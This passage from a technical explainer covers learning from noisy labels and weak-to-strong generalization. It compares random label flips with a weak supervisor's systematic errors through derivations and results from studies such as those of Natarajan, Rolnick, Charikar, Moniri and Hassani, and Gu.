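which is the loss it would have had with its correct label. The division by $1-a-b$ makes the loss more sensitive to chance, and the guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove becomes weaker as $a+b$ approaches 1.

The other method keeps the ordinary loss and gives the two kinds of label different weights. The weight is $1-\alpha$ for positive labels and $\alpha$ for negative ones, with

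$$\alpha = \frac{1-a+b}{2}$$

For rates of 0.4 and 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.35. In effect, the student answers "positive" when the probability of a noisy positive label is above 0.35 instead of 0.5. By the formula for noisy labels, this happens exactly when $p(x)$ is above 0.5. When positives are flipped more often than negatives, positive labels are more reliable, so they get more weight.

Natarajan and colleagues tested both methods. On an artificial dataset whose two classes a straight line can separate, the corrected loss reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels in each class flipped. On a harder artificial dataset, a standard classifier scored 90.8% without noise and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped. The weighting made no difference in this second test because the two flip rates were equal, so the result comes from averaging alone.

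Results were worse on small real datasets. On a set of 270 heart patients, the corrected loss scored 83.0% with 20% of each class flipped. With 40% flipped, it scored 57.0%, because there were too few patients for the flips to average out well. Always choosing the larger class would have scored about 56%.

The rates may be unknown, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in applying such corrections. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, show that a learner can estimate the rates from the noisy labels. By the formula above, the probability of a positive label is never lower than $b$, and it equals $b$ for inputs that are certainly negative. The lowest probability in the data is therefore an estimate of $b$, and the same reasoning with the classes swapped gives $a$. If no input is certain, the estimates are too high.

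An experimenter could measure both of a weak supervisor's error rates on a held-out set with correct answers. The correction would then handle a supervisor that misses too many positives overall, but not one that always misses a particular kind of positive, because the correction treats all positives as equally likely to be mislabelled. Natarajan and colleagues left noise that depends on the example to future work.

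### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Networks trained on images can learn from labels that are barely better than chance. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labelled images and added as many as 100 randomly labelled images for each one. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten. With 100 random labels per correct one, about 11 labels in 101 are right, compared with 10.1 for pure guessing, and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10.

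A convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, still reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, a much simpler model, reached about 40%. On CIFAR-10, a large network scored 85% with 10 random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels per correct one, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time. Larger networks were generally more robust to the noise.

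To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, or about 23 times. The share of labels known to be correct fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of about 4.64. By the averaging argument, the data needed should grow with the square of that factor, or about 21.5 times, which is close to the observed increase.

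The researchers also looked for averaging during training. A network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Within a batch, the changes produced by random labels largely cancel out, while those produced by correct labels add up. Larger batches should therefore help, and they did when the researchers varied the batch size from 32 to 256. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

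In most of these experiments, the same image appeared many times with different labels, which makes averaging easier than it would be in a real dataset. Rolnick and colleagues tested whether this mattered on MNIST by putting the random labels on new images instead, and the results were essentially the same. Random labels did less harm on less relevant images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only half as much when the noisy examples came from a related dataset with other classes, and did not fall when they were meaningless patterns of pixels.

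### What the result implies for human errors

People give some wrong answers more often than others, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise on MNIST in which some wrong digits were more frequent than others. They used 20 random labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the correct digit was at least slightly more frequent than any wrong digit. It dropped sharply when the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the correct one.

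In online debates about AI risk, optimists took this experiment as evidence that biased human ratings would only slightly reduce an AI system's performance. Critics replied that the experiment was designed to keep the correct label the most frequent. If people usually give the wrong answer to some kind of question, a network trained on their answers should learn the wrong answer. The drop in performance when the correct label tied with a wrong one fits this prediction.

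The optimists answered that labeling many ones "seven", but fewer than half of them, is also a simple and regular error, and that it did little harm. The critics said this follows from how the test counts answers. The network can learn that a "one" is labeled "seven" 40% of the time and still answer "one". One objection was that accuracy on ImageNet fell well before any wrong label became as common as the correct label. Limited data would explain that, since a smaller gap between them takes more examples to detect.

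The derivations above support the critics on the main point. In this experiment the noise depended on the digit but not on the particular image, so the correct label was still the most common one for every kind of "one". The result is therefore little evidence about a supervisor who always misreads ones with a long upper stroke. Such a supervisor could label most ones correctly, and correct labels would still be in the minority for ones with that stroke. The optimists are right that a model can fail to learn a regular error, provided that the correct label is more common than the error on each kind of input.

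Some random labels are right by chance, so adding twenty random labels per correct one adds fewer than twenty wrong ones. With ten classes and uniform noise, 3 labels in 21 are correct on average, and the wrong ones outnumber them by 6 to 1. The correct label can remain the most frequent of the ten only if wrong labels outnumber correct ones by less than 9 to 1.

### Where averaging fails

Priebe and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy under symmetric noise, up to the rate at which the labels become useless. That rate is one half for two classes and higher for many-class tasks. A real student may have too few examples well before that point, especially since the amount of data needed rises steeply near one half. This may partly explain why Qwen2-0.5B did so much worse at a flip rate of 40% than at 30% in the previous section's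 fine-tuning results.

The choice of model and loss can also get in the way. The best decision stays the same among all possible rules, but a learner limited to simple rules may settle on a different one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that a common family of training methods can end up close to random guessing even under symmetric noise. Some losses avoid this. If $\ell_+ + \ell_-$ is always equal to a constant $C$, the expected loss for a true positive under symmetric flips is

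$$(1-\eta)\,\ell_+ + \eta\,\ell_- = (1-2\eta)\,\ell_+ + \eta C$$

and the same holds for negatives. The noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the rule with the lowest loss is the same as without noise, even in a limited set of rules. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that learners with such losses approach the noise-free result as the data grow. Ordinary cross-entropy does not have this property.

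Large networks can also memorise the flips. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Their networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly, several with 100% accuracy, and scored about 10% on the test, which is chance. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. With common safeguards against overfitting switched on, it still fitted about 90% of the labels, although one smaller network failed to learn random labels under one of the safeguards.

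Memorisation reduces averaging because a single training example can then determine the student's answer for similar inputs. For example, a student might give each new input the label of the most similar training example. If the two inputs share a true label, the student is wrong whenever the training label was flipped. At a flip rate of 30%, its accuracy is 70%, the same as that of its labels, so its PGR is 0.

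Neural networks usually do better than this. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance. The networks had learned the real pattern and memorised the exceptions. Researchers are still discussing why a perfect fit to the training data often does so little harm, a question that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls "the generalization puzzle".

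Memorisation takes repetition, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the training set. A student that sees each example once or twice has less chance to memorise wrong labels, which may help explain why the students of Burns and colleagues often kept improving until the end of training when their labels were randomly flipped. Random flips may do more harm when a student trains for many passes.

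## Why a weak model's errors are passed on

A weak model's errors depend on the input, so a student can learn them the same way it learns correct answers. How many it learns depends on what its own features can express and how closely it fits its labels. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers, which let them decide in advance whether the student could copy its supervisor.

### A student that can copy its supervisor exactly

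This is the SciQ comparison from the first section, which used 10,000 examples for the supervisors and 13,000 for the student. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each example into a long list of numbers, called its features. The supervisors and students were all logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a learned weight and answer "yes" if the sum is above a cut-off.

Each supervisor used only the first $k$ features, while the student used all of them. The student could therefore copy any supervisor exactly by using the supervisor's weights for the first $k$ features and a weight of zero for the rest.

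The researchers compared three kinds of training labels. They charted the results and gave no accuracies in the text.

| Training labels | Can the student predict the errors? | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a supervisor with $k$ features | Yes | About the same as the supervisor's |
| Correct labels, flipped at random to the same accuracy | No | Substantially higher than that of the labels |
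| Labels from the 300-feature supervisor, with random flips added | Only the supervisor's errors | Close to the 300-feature supervisor's |

When the student was trained on the supervisor's own labels, the two agreed on far more test questions than the supervisor got right, so the student had learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to the limited number of examples and a light penalty on large weights.

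A student trained on the mixed labels can remove the random errors and still keep the supervisor's errors. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is 75% accurate and the experimenter flips a random 20% of its labels. The share of correct labels falls to $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. A student that averages out the flips gets back to 75%, which is 10 points above the accuracy of its labels and equal to that of its supervisor.

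### What the student inherits

The reason is easiest to see with squared error and unlimited data. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct numerical answer for input $x$, such as a film's true rating, and let $g(x)$ be the supervisor's prediction. The supervisor's error is $e = g - f^*$. Its mean squared error, written $\|e\|^2$, is the average of $e(x)^2$ over all inputs.

The student can produce any weighted sum of its features. Training picks the sum that is closest to $g$ in mean squared error. To find it, split the supervisor's error into two parts:

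$$e = e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$$

Here $e_{\text{in}}$ is a weighted sum of the student's features, and $e_{\text{out}}$ is uncorrelated with all of them, in the sense that its average product with each feature is zero. If the correct answer is also a weighted sum of the student's features, the closest the student can get to $g = f^* + e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$ is

$$f^* + e_{\text{in}}$$

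The student inherits $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $e_{\text{out}}$. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their squares add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\underbrace{\|e\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} = \underbrace{\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} + \underbrace{\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2}_{\text{gain}}$$

Suppose a weak model's film ratings have two unrelated errors. The ratings rise with the length of the review, which adds 0.36 to the mean squared error, and they vary with how the model splits rare words into pieces, which adds 0.64. If a student trained on these ratings has a feature for length but none that tracks the word splitting, it reproduces only the first error, so its mean squared error is 0.36, compared with 1.00 for the weak model.

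In the SciQ experiment, the student could learn every function the supervisor could. If the student can also learn the correct function, then $e_{\text{out}}$ is zero and there is no gain. Logistic regression does not minimise squared error, but the outcome was much the same.

### Measuring the gain without correct labels

The difference between the supervisor's prediction $g$ and the student's prediction $f^* + e_{\text{in}}$ is $e_{\text{out}}$. An experimenter can therefore measure the gain without correct labels by comparing the two models' predictions. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the mean squared difference the misfit. They prove that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit if the student can represent the correct answer and chooses from a convex set of functions. A set is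 convex if the average of any two of its members also belongs to it, as with weighted sums of features.

The proof uses the same geometry. The student is the point of the set closest to the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the correct answer form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance between the supervisor and the correct answer is at least the sum of the student's squared distances to each. For weighted sums, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit.

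In simulations with small neural networks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost exactly the misfit. They also trained a large chemistry model, MolBERT, on the predictions of much smaller models for three properties of molecules, and there the gain matched the misfit less closely. For one property, lipophilicity, they compared eight supervisors, and the gain fell short of the misfit by between 0.04 and 0.17 in each case. Such shortfalls can occur when the student has limited data or cannot quite represent the correct answer. The misfit was still useful for choosing a student, because the one with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit also had the lowest true error of the eight, 1.07.

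Extending this reasoning from squared error to accuracy is less safe, and Charikar and colleagues leave classification to future work. When a student disagrees with its supervisor on a yes-or-no question, it has either corrected a mistake or made a new one. Its gain in accuracy is the share of questions it corrects minus the share on which it makes new mistakes, so the gain can't be larger than the disagreement and may be much smaller. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 16% of questions could be anywhere from 16 percentage points less accurate to 16 points more accurate.

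### When the student cannot represent the correct answer

A student whose features do not capture the correct answer makes some errors even with perfect labels. Let $B$ be its mean squared error in that case. Li and Cai show that for a student of this linear kind

$$\text{student's error} = B + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2, \qquad \text{gain} = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - B$$

The student now improves on its supervisor only if it filters out more than its own shortcomings add.

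The earlier example with a supervisor error of 5 follows from these formulas. The error has components of 4 and 1, and $B$ is 2. If the student can express only the component of 1, its error is $2 + 1 = 3$ and it gains 2. If it can express only the component of 4, its error is $2 + 4 = 6$ and it does worse than its supervisor by 1. These figures are averages over two supervisors, but for a single supervisor with an error of 5, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7, depending on how the error divides.

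A large misfit alone is no longer a good sign. If the supervisor is perfect and the student is not, the two still disagree, but the misfit equals $B$, which is how much the student loses relative to the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they had the better model supervise the worse one, and their plot of gain against misfit became its mirror image.

Li and Cai give an example in which the predictions don't determine whether the student is more or less accurate than the supervisor. The variables $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent coin tosses, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The supervisor predicts $2u + z + v$. The student has features for $u$ and $z$ only, so it learns $2u + z$, and the misfit is 1.

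| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

Both models make the same predictions in both cases, so the experimenter cannot tell which case applies without some correct labels, however many unlabelled inputs are available. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic, and they do not show how often a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student diverge in practice.

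### The same calculation for random flips

Random flips also give the student a gain in squared error, but for a different reason. For example, suppose the correct answers are $+1$ and $-1$ and the student can represent them. Let $\eta$ again be the flip probability, below one half.

A flipped label is 2 away from the correct one, so its squared error is 4, and the mean squared error of the labels is $4\eta$. A student with unlimited data learns the average label for each input, which is $(1-2\eta)$ times the correct answer, as derived in the previous section. It is off by $2\eta$ everywhere, so

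$$\text{label error} = 4\eta, \qquad \text{student's error} = 4\eta^2, \qquad \text{gain} = 4\eta(1-\eta)$$

The gain is exactly the variance of the labels around their average. Compare this with a weak model that gets the same share of labels wrong and whose errors the student can fully express. At $\eta = 0.3$ the results are:

| Labels | Label error | Student's error | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
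| Random flips | 1.2 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Weak model the student can copy | 1.2 | 1.2 | 70% |

The remaining error of 0.36 under flips is only the lack of confidence from the previous section, which does not affect accuracy.

The misfit between this student and its flipped labels is also $4\eta(1-\eta)$, so the identity above holds numerically. But the student has averaged out variation that no feature of the input can predict, rather than filtered out a pattern it could not express. This difference matters when the student gets more capable, because extra features can move part of a weak model's error from $e_{\text{out}}$ to $e_{\text{in}}$, so that the student inherits more of it. Extra features do not make random flips more predictable, although a student with many features needs more data to average them out.

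### Chance and missing features

A weak model's error also has a part that is due to chance. If the experimenter trained the same small model on another sample of examples, some of its mistakes would change. Let $\bar{g}$ be its average prediction over all the samples it might have trained on. The expected error then splits into two terms:

$$E\|g - f^*\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\bar{g} - f^*\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E\|g - \bar{g}\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

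The word-counting model from the first section has both bias and variance. Its bias makes it misread "not bad" however many reviews it trains on, because it has no feature for word order. Variance affects its weight for "sequel", which depends on whether the few reviews in its sample with that word happened to be negative.

The student cannot average out this variance as it does random flips, because a single trained supervisor labels all the examples. If that supervisor gives "sequel" too negative a weight, it shifts the labels of all reviews containing the word toward negative. Suppose instead that each review had its own copy of the supervisor, trained on a separate sample. The errors on "sequel" would then differ from review to review and largely cancel out, but the error on "not bad" would remain.

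With one supervisor, the student can still avoid some of the variance if it shares only some of the supervisor's features. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) cites a study by Dong and colleagues (2025) of linear models whose error is almost all variance. In that study, the student improves on its supervisor when its features have a lower intrinsic dimension, which roughly means that it describes the data with fewer independent patterns. If chance errors are spread evenly over 100 patterns and the student can express only 20 of those patterns, it inherits a fifth of the error.

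Missing features are harder to correct. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive how far the student's predictions end up from those of the strong ceiling model. For $n$ examples with correct labels $y$, the mean squared gap is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|P_s\,(I - P_w)\,y\big\|^2$$

$P_w$ keeps the part of the labels that the weak supervisor can express with its main features, and $I - P_w$ keeps the rest. Applying $P_s$ to that remainder keeps the part that the student can express. The student therefore falls short on exactly the part of the task that it could have learned but its supervisor could not.

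Xue and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the student removes more than half of the error. The correct answer $y$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor does not see $y$ directly but has a noisy feature,

$$\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is independent noise with the same mean and variance. The supervisor's best prediction is this feature multiplied by $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its error is $-0.4y + 0.49\zeta$, with a mean square of $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$.

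The student has $y$ itself as a feature but nothing that tracks $\zeta$, so it learns to predict $0.6y$. Its predictions are shrunk toward zero like the supervisor's, which adds 0.16 to the error, but they leave out the noise, which added another 0.24 to the supervisor's error. If both models were used to classify whether $y$ is positive, the supervisor would be right about 78% of the time and the student always.

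More training data for the supervisor would not help, since its error comes from a poor feature, not chance. The student still corrects part of that error. If the student also had a feature for $\zeta$, it could copy the supervisor completely, and its error would be 0.40 again.

The student in this example fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, because it uses a very large number of irrelevant features to memorise $\zeta$ for each training example. These features contribute almost nothing on new inputs, so a student can reproduce its supervisor's mistakes on the training set without repeating them on the test set. Close agreement with the supervisor on the training set therefore doesn't prove that the student has inherited its mistakes.

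Xue and colleagues tested the formula on real models by using the models' internal features to estimate how much the student could express that the supervisor could not. They tested 150 small chemistry models supervising MolBERT, 22 text-embedding models supervising a stronger one, and 28 language models supervising Qwen-7B. The estimate needs no labels, and it correlated strongly with the student's error in all three groups. However, when the supervisor is more capable, there is less that only the student can express, and the supervisor probably also makes fewer mistakes, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of where the mistakes lie. The estimate also depends on two settings that the theory does not determine for real models.

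Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyze errors from chance and from missing features together, for linear models that learn in small steps from one example at a time. They divide the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on from the supervisor's training, and error from the student's own training. The student can reduce the passed-on noise and so come closer to what it would have learned from an ideally trained supervisor. It would still inherit any of that ideal supervisor's errors that it could represent.

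### Penalties on large weights

A student can reduce inherited variance even when it has all the supervisor's features, if training stops it from fitting the labels too closely. One way to do this is ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, pulling all weights towards zero.

Suppose the supervisor's prediction is the correct answer plus an unrelated chance error, each with a mean square of 1. Suppose also that the student has unlimited data and that its features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Ridge regression then multiplies the supervisor's weights by a constant $c = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The student loses a share $1-c$ of the correct answer and keeps a share $c$ of the error, so its own error is

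$$(1-c)^2 + c^2$$

Without a penalty, $c$ is 1 and the student's error is 1, the same as the supervisor's. With $\lambda = 1$, $c$ is 0.5 and the error falls to 0.5. A stronger penalty that lowers $c$ to 0.25 raises the error to 0.625.

This works only if the supervisor's own penalty was too weak. Moniri and Hassani study a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression, with many features and comparably many examples. The best penalty for the supervisor is

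$$\lambda^* = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in its training labels, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of examples. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, 500 features and 1,000 examples, $\lambda^*$ is 0.5. They prove that if the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, no ridge student can beat it. If the penalty is lower and the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small penalty gives the student a gain. With fewer examples than features, the student's penalty has to lie within a certain range, and for some supervisors no penalty is enough.

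This kind of gain may not show up in accuracy. In the calculation above, the student multiplies each of the supervisor's predictions by the same positive constant. This doesn't change their signs, so as a yes-or-no classifier the student makes the same mistakes as its supervisor, and its PGR is 0. To correct classifications, the student has to shrink some patterns more than others.

According to Moniri and Hassani, a student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible uniform penalty if the student penalises some features more than others in a way that suits the task. They suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could have this effect by giving the student a stronger initial tendency towards the right kind of answer.

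### Stopping early

Early stopping also shrinks some patterns more than others. A model that learns in small steps picks up a pattern quickly if its features vary a lot along that pattern, and slowly if they vary little. For squared error, the share of a pattern that the student has learned after $t$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \gamma v)^t$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $v$ is the variance of the features along the pattern. Take a step size of 0.1, a correct answer that lies along a pattern with variance 1, and a supervisor error that lies along one with variance 0.01.

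| Steps | Share of the correct answer learned | Share of the supervisor's error learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5% |
| 500 | 100% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99% |

After 50 steps the student has learned almost the whole answer and little of the error. By 5,000 steps it has learned both. The same reasoning may explain why Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall when they trained language models on weak labels. If the variances were reversed, the student would learn the error first and stopping early would do harm.

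Moniri and Hassani cite a proof by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) that early stopping is essential when the student is a much wider network than its supervisor and both have random, fixed first-layer features. Without early stopping, the student would copy the supervisor's errors, because it can express nearly everything the supervisor can. The supervisor in the proof is already optimally trained, so the student's gain does not come from making up for too weak a penalty in the supervisor's training.

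A single pass through the data has a similar effect. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, a model trained this way learns the patterns whose variance is above a threshold and barely learns the others. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a student that sees more data learns finer patterns, including finer errors.

A shortage of data can limit copying without any penalty or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a linear student with the same features and training rule as its supervisor, trained until it fits its labels exactly. When the number of labels $m$ is smaller than the number of features $p$, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the training rule produces the smallest. The student therefore learns only the part of the supervisor's weights that the $m$ inputs reveal. If this part has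 more of the correct answer and less of the chance error, the student is more accurate than its supervisor. Once there are as many independent inputs as features, only the supervisor's weights fit, and the gain is zero.

The best number of labels depends on the data. If the features' variances fall off slowly from the largest to the smallest, the student can gain at any number of labels below $p$, but if they fall off quickly, it gains only within part of that range. Then, some noise levels give two separate ranges where the student gains, with a loss in between. When the student has more features than its supervisor, labels or features, whichever are scarcer, determine how much error the student filters out.

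### What happens with unlimited labels

The difference between random flips and weak-model errors is clearest with unlimited data. The table assumes a two-class task, a student that can represent the correct answers, and training that fits the labels as closely as possible, without a penalty or early stopping.

| Training labels | What the student learns | PGR in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, fewer than half | The correct answers | 1 |
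| A supervisor the student can fully copy | The supervisor's answers | 0 |
| The same supervisor, with random flips added | The supervisor's answers | 0 measured from the supervisor, positive measured from the labels |

In practice the values will be close to 1 and 0, not exact, because data is limited and models are imperfect. Real supervisors fall between the two, since a student can usually express only some of their errors. If the gap is measured in squared error instead of accuracy, a linear student recovers a share of $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 / \|e\|^2$, which is 0.64 in the film-rating example.

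Students approach these limits at different speeds. A linear student with $p$ features needs only about $p$ labels to copy a supervisor it can fully express, because the labels contain no randomness. With random flips, chance adds roughly $4\eta(1-\eta)\,p/n$ to the student's squared error when the number of labels $n$ is much larger than $p$. For 100 features and a flip rate of 30%, the student's squared error is then:

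| Number of labels | Random flips | Weak model the student can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.36 | 1.2 |

When there are only slightly more labels than features, the approximation fails, and chance errors can make the student trained on randomly flipped labels worse than the one that copies a weak model. The advantage of random flips at equal label accuracy therefore depends on the size of the training set as well as on the supervisor.

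## Where the mistakes fall and how many classes there are

Random flips sometimes harm a student more than model errors do. Gu and colleagues compared the two on images in 2021 and found that flips did less harm on tasks with two classes but more harm on a task with 100. Theirs is the closest controlled comparison outside language models.

### Paired label sets on four image tasks

As in their comparison with human labels, the researchers trained rater models on part of the data, here about half, and had them label the rest. They used 10 to 20 raters for each task and varied the architecture, learning rate and length of training to get low, medium and high error rates. Each image got one hard label from a randomly chosen rater. For the paired set, the researchers flipped each correct label with a probability equal to the raters' error rate.

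The students were ResNet50 networks, a standard type for images. Two of the tasks, Cats vs Dogs and PatchCamelyon (scans of lymph node tissue), had two classes. The other two were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes.

Gu and colleagues trained students with plain cross-entropy and with four methods for noisy labels. Bootstrap mixes each label with the student's own prediction, and MCSoftMax models how uncertain the label of each input is. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which selects examples with probably correct labels for the other to train on. MentorMix gives suspect labels less weight and blends pairs of examples. The table shows the students' test accuracy, in percent, for plain cross-entropy and MentorMix.

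| Task | Wrong labels | Plain, model errors | Plain, random flips | MentorMix, model errors | MentorMix, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats vs Dogs | 9% | 92.0 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 20% | 85.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 29% | 82.0 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| PatchCamelyon | 10% | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.7 |
| PatchCamelyon | 18% | 78.9 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
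| PatchCamelyon | 23% | 75.7 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 83.6 | 78.7 | 85.5 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19% | 78.4 | 72.9 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 60.1 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 58.8 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38% | 51.1 | 34.4 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 46.7 | 29.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |

Five methods and three error rates make 15 comparisons per task. Students trained on random flips were more accurate than those trained on real weak-model errors in all 15 comparisons on Cats vs Dogs, 13 on PatchCamelyon, 8 on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. Some of the differences on the two-class tasks are small compared with the variation between runs, but their direction is consistent.

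On CIFAR-10, the result depends on the training method. With plain training, model errors did less harm than random flips at the two lower error rates. With Co-Teaching or MentorMix, random flips did less harm at all three error rates.

The comparison on Cats vs Dogs can serve as a test of weak-to-strong generalization, although it was not designed as one. In another of their experiments, a ResNet50 reached 97.8% on this task with correct labels. With that figure as the ceiling and the share of correct labels as the weak accuracy, plain training at a 20% error rate gives a PGR of 0.30 for model errors and 0.49 for random flips. On PatchCamelyon at a 23% error rate, the plainly trained student scored below the labels' 77% accuracy with model errors and above it with random flips.

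With either kind of label, no student on CIFAR-100 was more accurate than the labels it was trained on, which were 75%, 62% and 57% accurate. The reversal on this task is therefore about which kind of error reduces student accuracy less.

### Errors near the decision boundary

Gu and colleagues attribute the two-class results to where the errors fall. A model that tells cats from dogs makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous pictures, close to the boundary between the classes. Those are also the pictures from which a student would learn exactly where the boundary lies.

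A simple case shows when such errors matter. Suppose inputs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "positive" above 0.5. A weak model that has learned a cut-off of 0.6 mislabels the 10% of inputs that score between 0.5 and 0.6. A student that can learn any cut-off will learn 0.6 from its labels, however many it gets.

Suppose instead that there are many weak models, with cut-offs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and each input gets its label from one of them at random. It is still the case that 10% of the labels are wrong and that the errors gather near 0.5. But at every score except 0.5 itself, more than half of the labels are correct, so a student with enough data learns the right cut-off.

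The student needs much more data than it would with random flips. At a score of 0.52, the label is wrong 45% of the time. By the rule that the data needed grows with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the error rate, the student needs about 100 times as many labels there as it would if they were correct. If the experimenter instead flips 10% of labels at random, the factor is 1.6 at every score.

Errors near the boundary are therefore harmful when data is limited, and more data won't undo the harm if the errors lean to one side. Gu and colleagues' labels came from many raters, so some of their individual errors should average out. Labels from a single weak supervisor, as in the usual weak-to-strong test, would probably have done more harm on the two-class tasks.

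### Wrong labels that are nearly right

A wrong label in a two-class task is always the opposite of the correct one, but in a task with 100 classes it can name a similar class. The classes in CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five, and one group is the trees maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model may mistake one mammal for another but rarely a mammal for a vehicle, so its errors blur only the boundaries between similar classes.

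Random flips do not depend on these groups. Of the 99 possible wrong labels for a maple, 95 are not trees. At a 43% flip rate, about 41% of all labels fall in the wrong group, whereas a weak model that confuses only classes within a group would produce no such labels.

The difference can be expressed as the information in each label. Suppose all $K$ classes are equally common, a label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and its error is equally likely to be any of $r$ classes. Each label then carries, in bits,

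$$I = \log_2 K - H(\eta) - \eta \log_2 r$$

where $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\eta$. Picking one of 100 classes takes 6.6 bits. At a 43% error rate, a label carries 2.8 bits if the error can be any of the 99 wrong classes and 4.8 bits if it can only be one of the four in the same group. With two classes, $r$ is always 1, so this advantage of model errors disappears.

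### The averaging argument and limited data

By the averaging argument, random flips should hurt less as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100 at a 43% flip rate, the correct class keeps 57% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 0.4%. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves that a certain kind of robust loss tolerates symmetric noise up to a rate of $1 - 1/K$, which is 99% for 100 classes. The limit for asymmetric noise is one half. Yet the plainly trained student scored lower with random flips (29.9%) than with model errors (46.7%).

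Limited data can reconcile the two. The students got at most about half of CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class, and ten times as many per class on CIFAR-10. With so few examples, a network can memorise individual labels instead of averaging over them.

The results for MentorMix support this reading. Random flips are easy to identify because a maple labelled "bridge" conflicts with the labels on almost every other picture of a maple. Once the training method gave suspect labels less weight, the advantage of model errors over random flips on CIFAR-100 shrank from about 17 percentage points to between 1 and 2.6. Gu and colleagues also found that, on both CIFAR tasks, methods for noisy labels usually improved accuracy less when the errors came from models than when they were random.

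Theoretical results on small datasets are also mixed. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student with scarce data can overfit harmlessly or fail through harmful overfitting, depending on how much data it has. With abundant data, the student corrects labels early in training, but overtraining can then undo part of the gain.

### Is confusion between similar classes milder?

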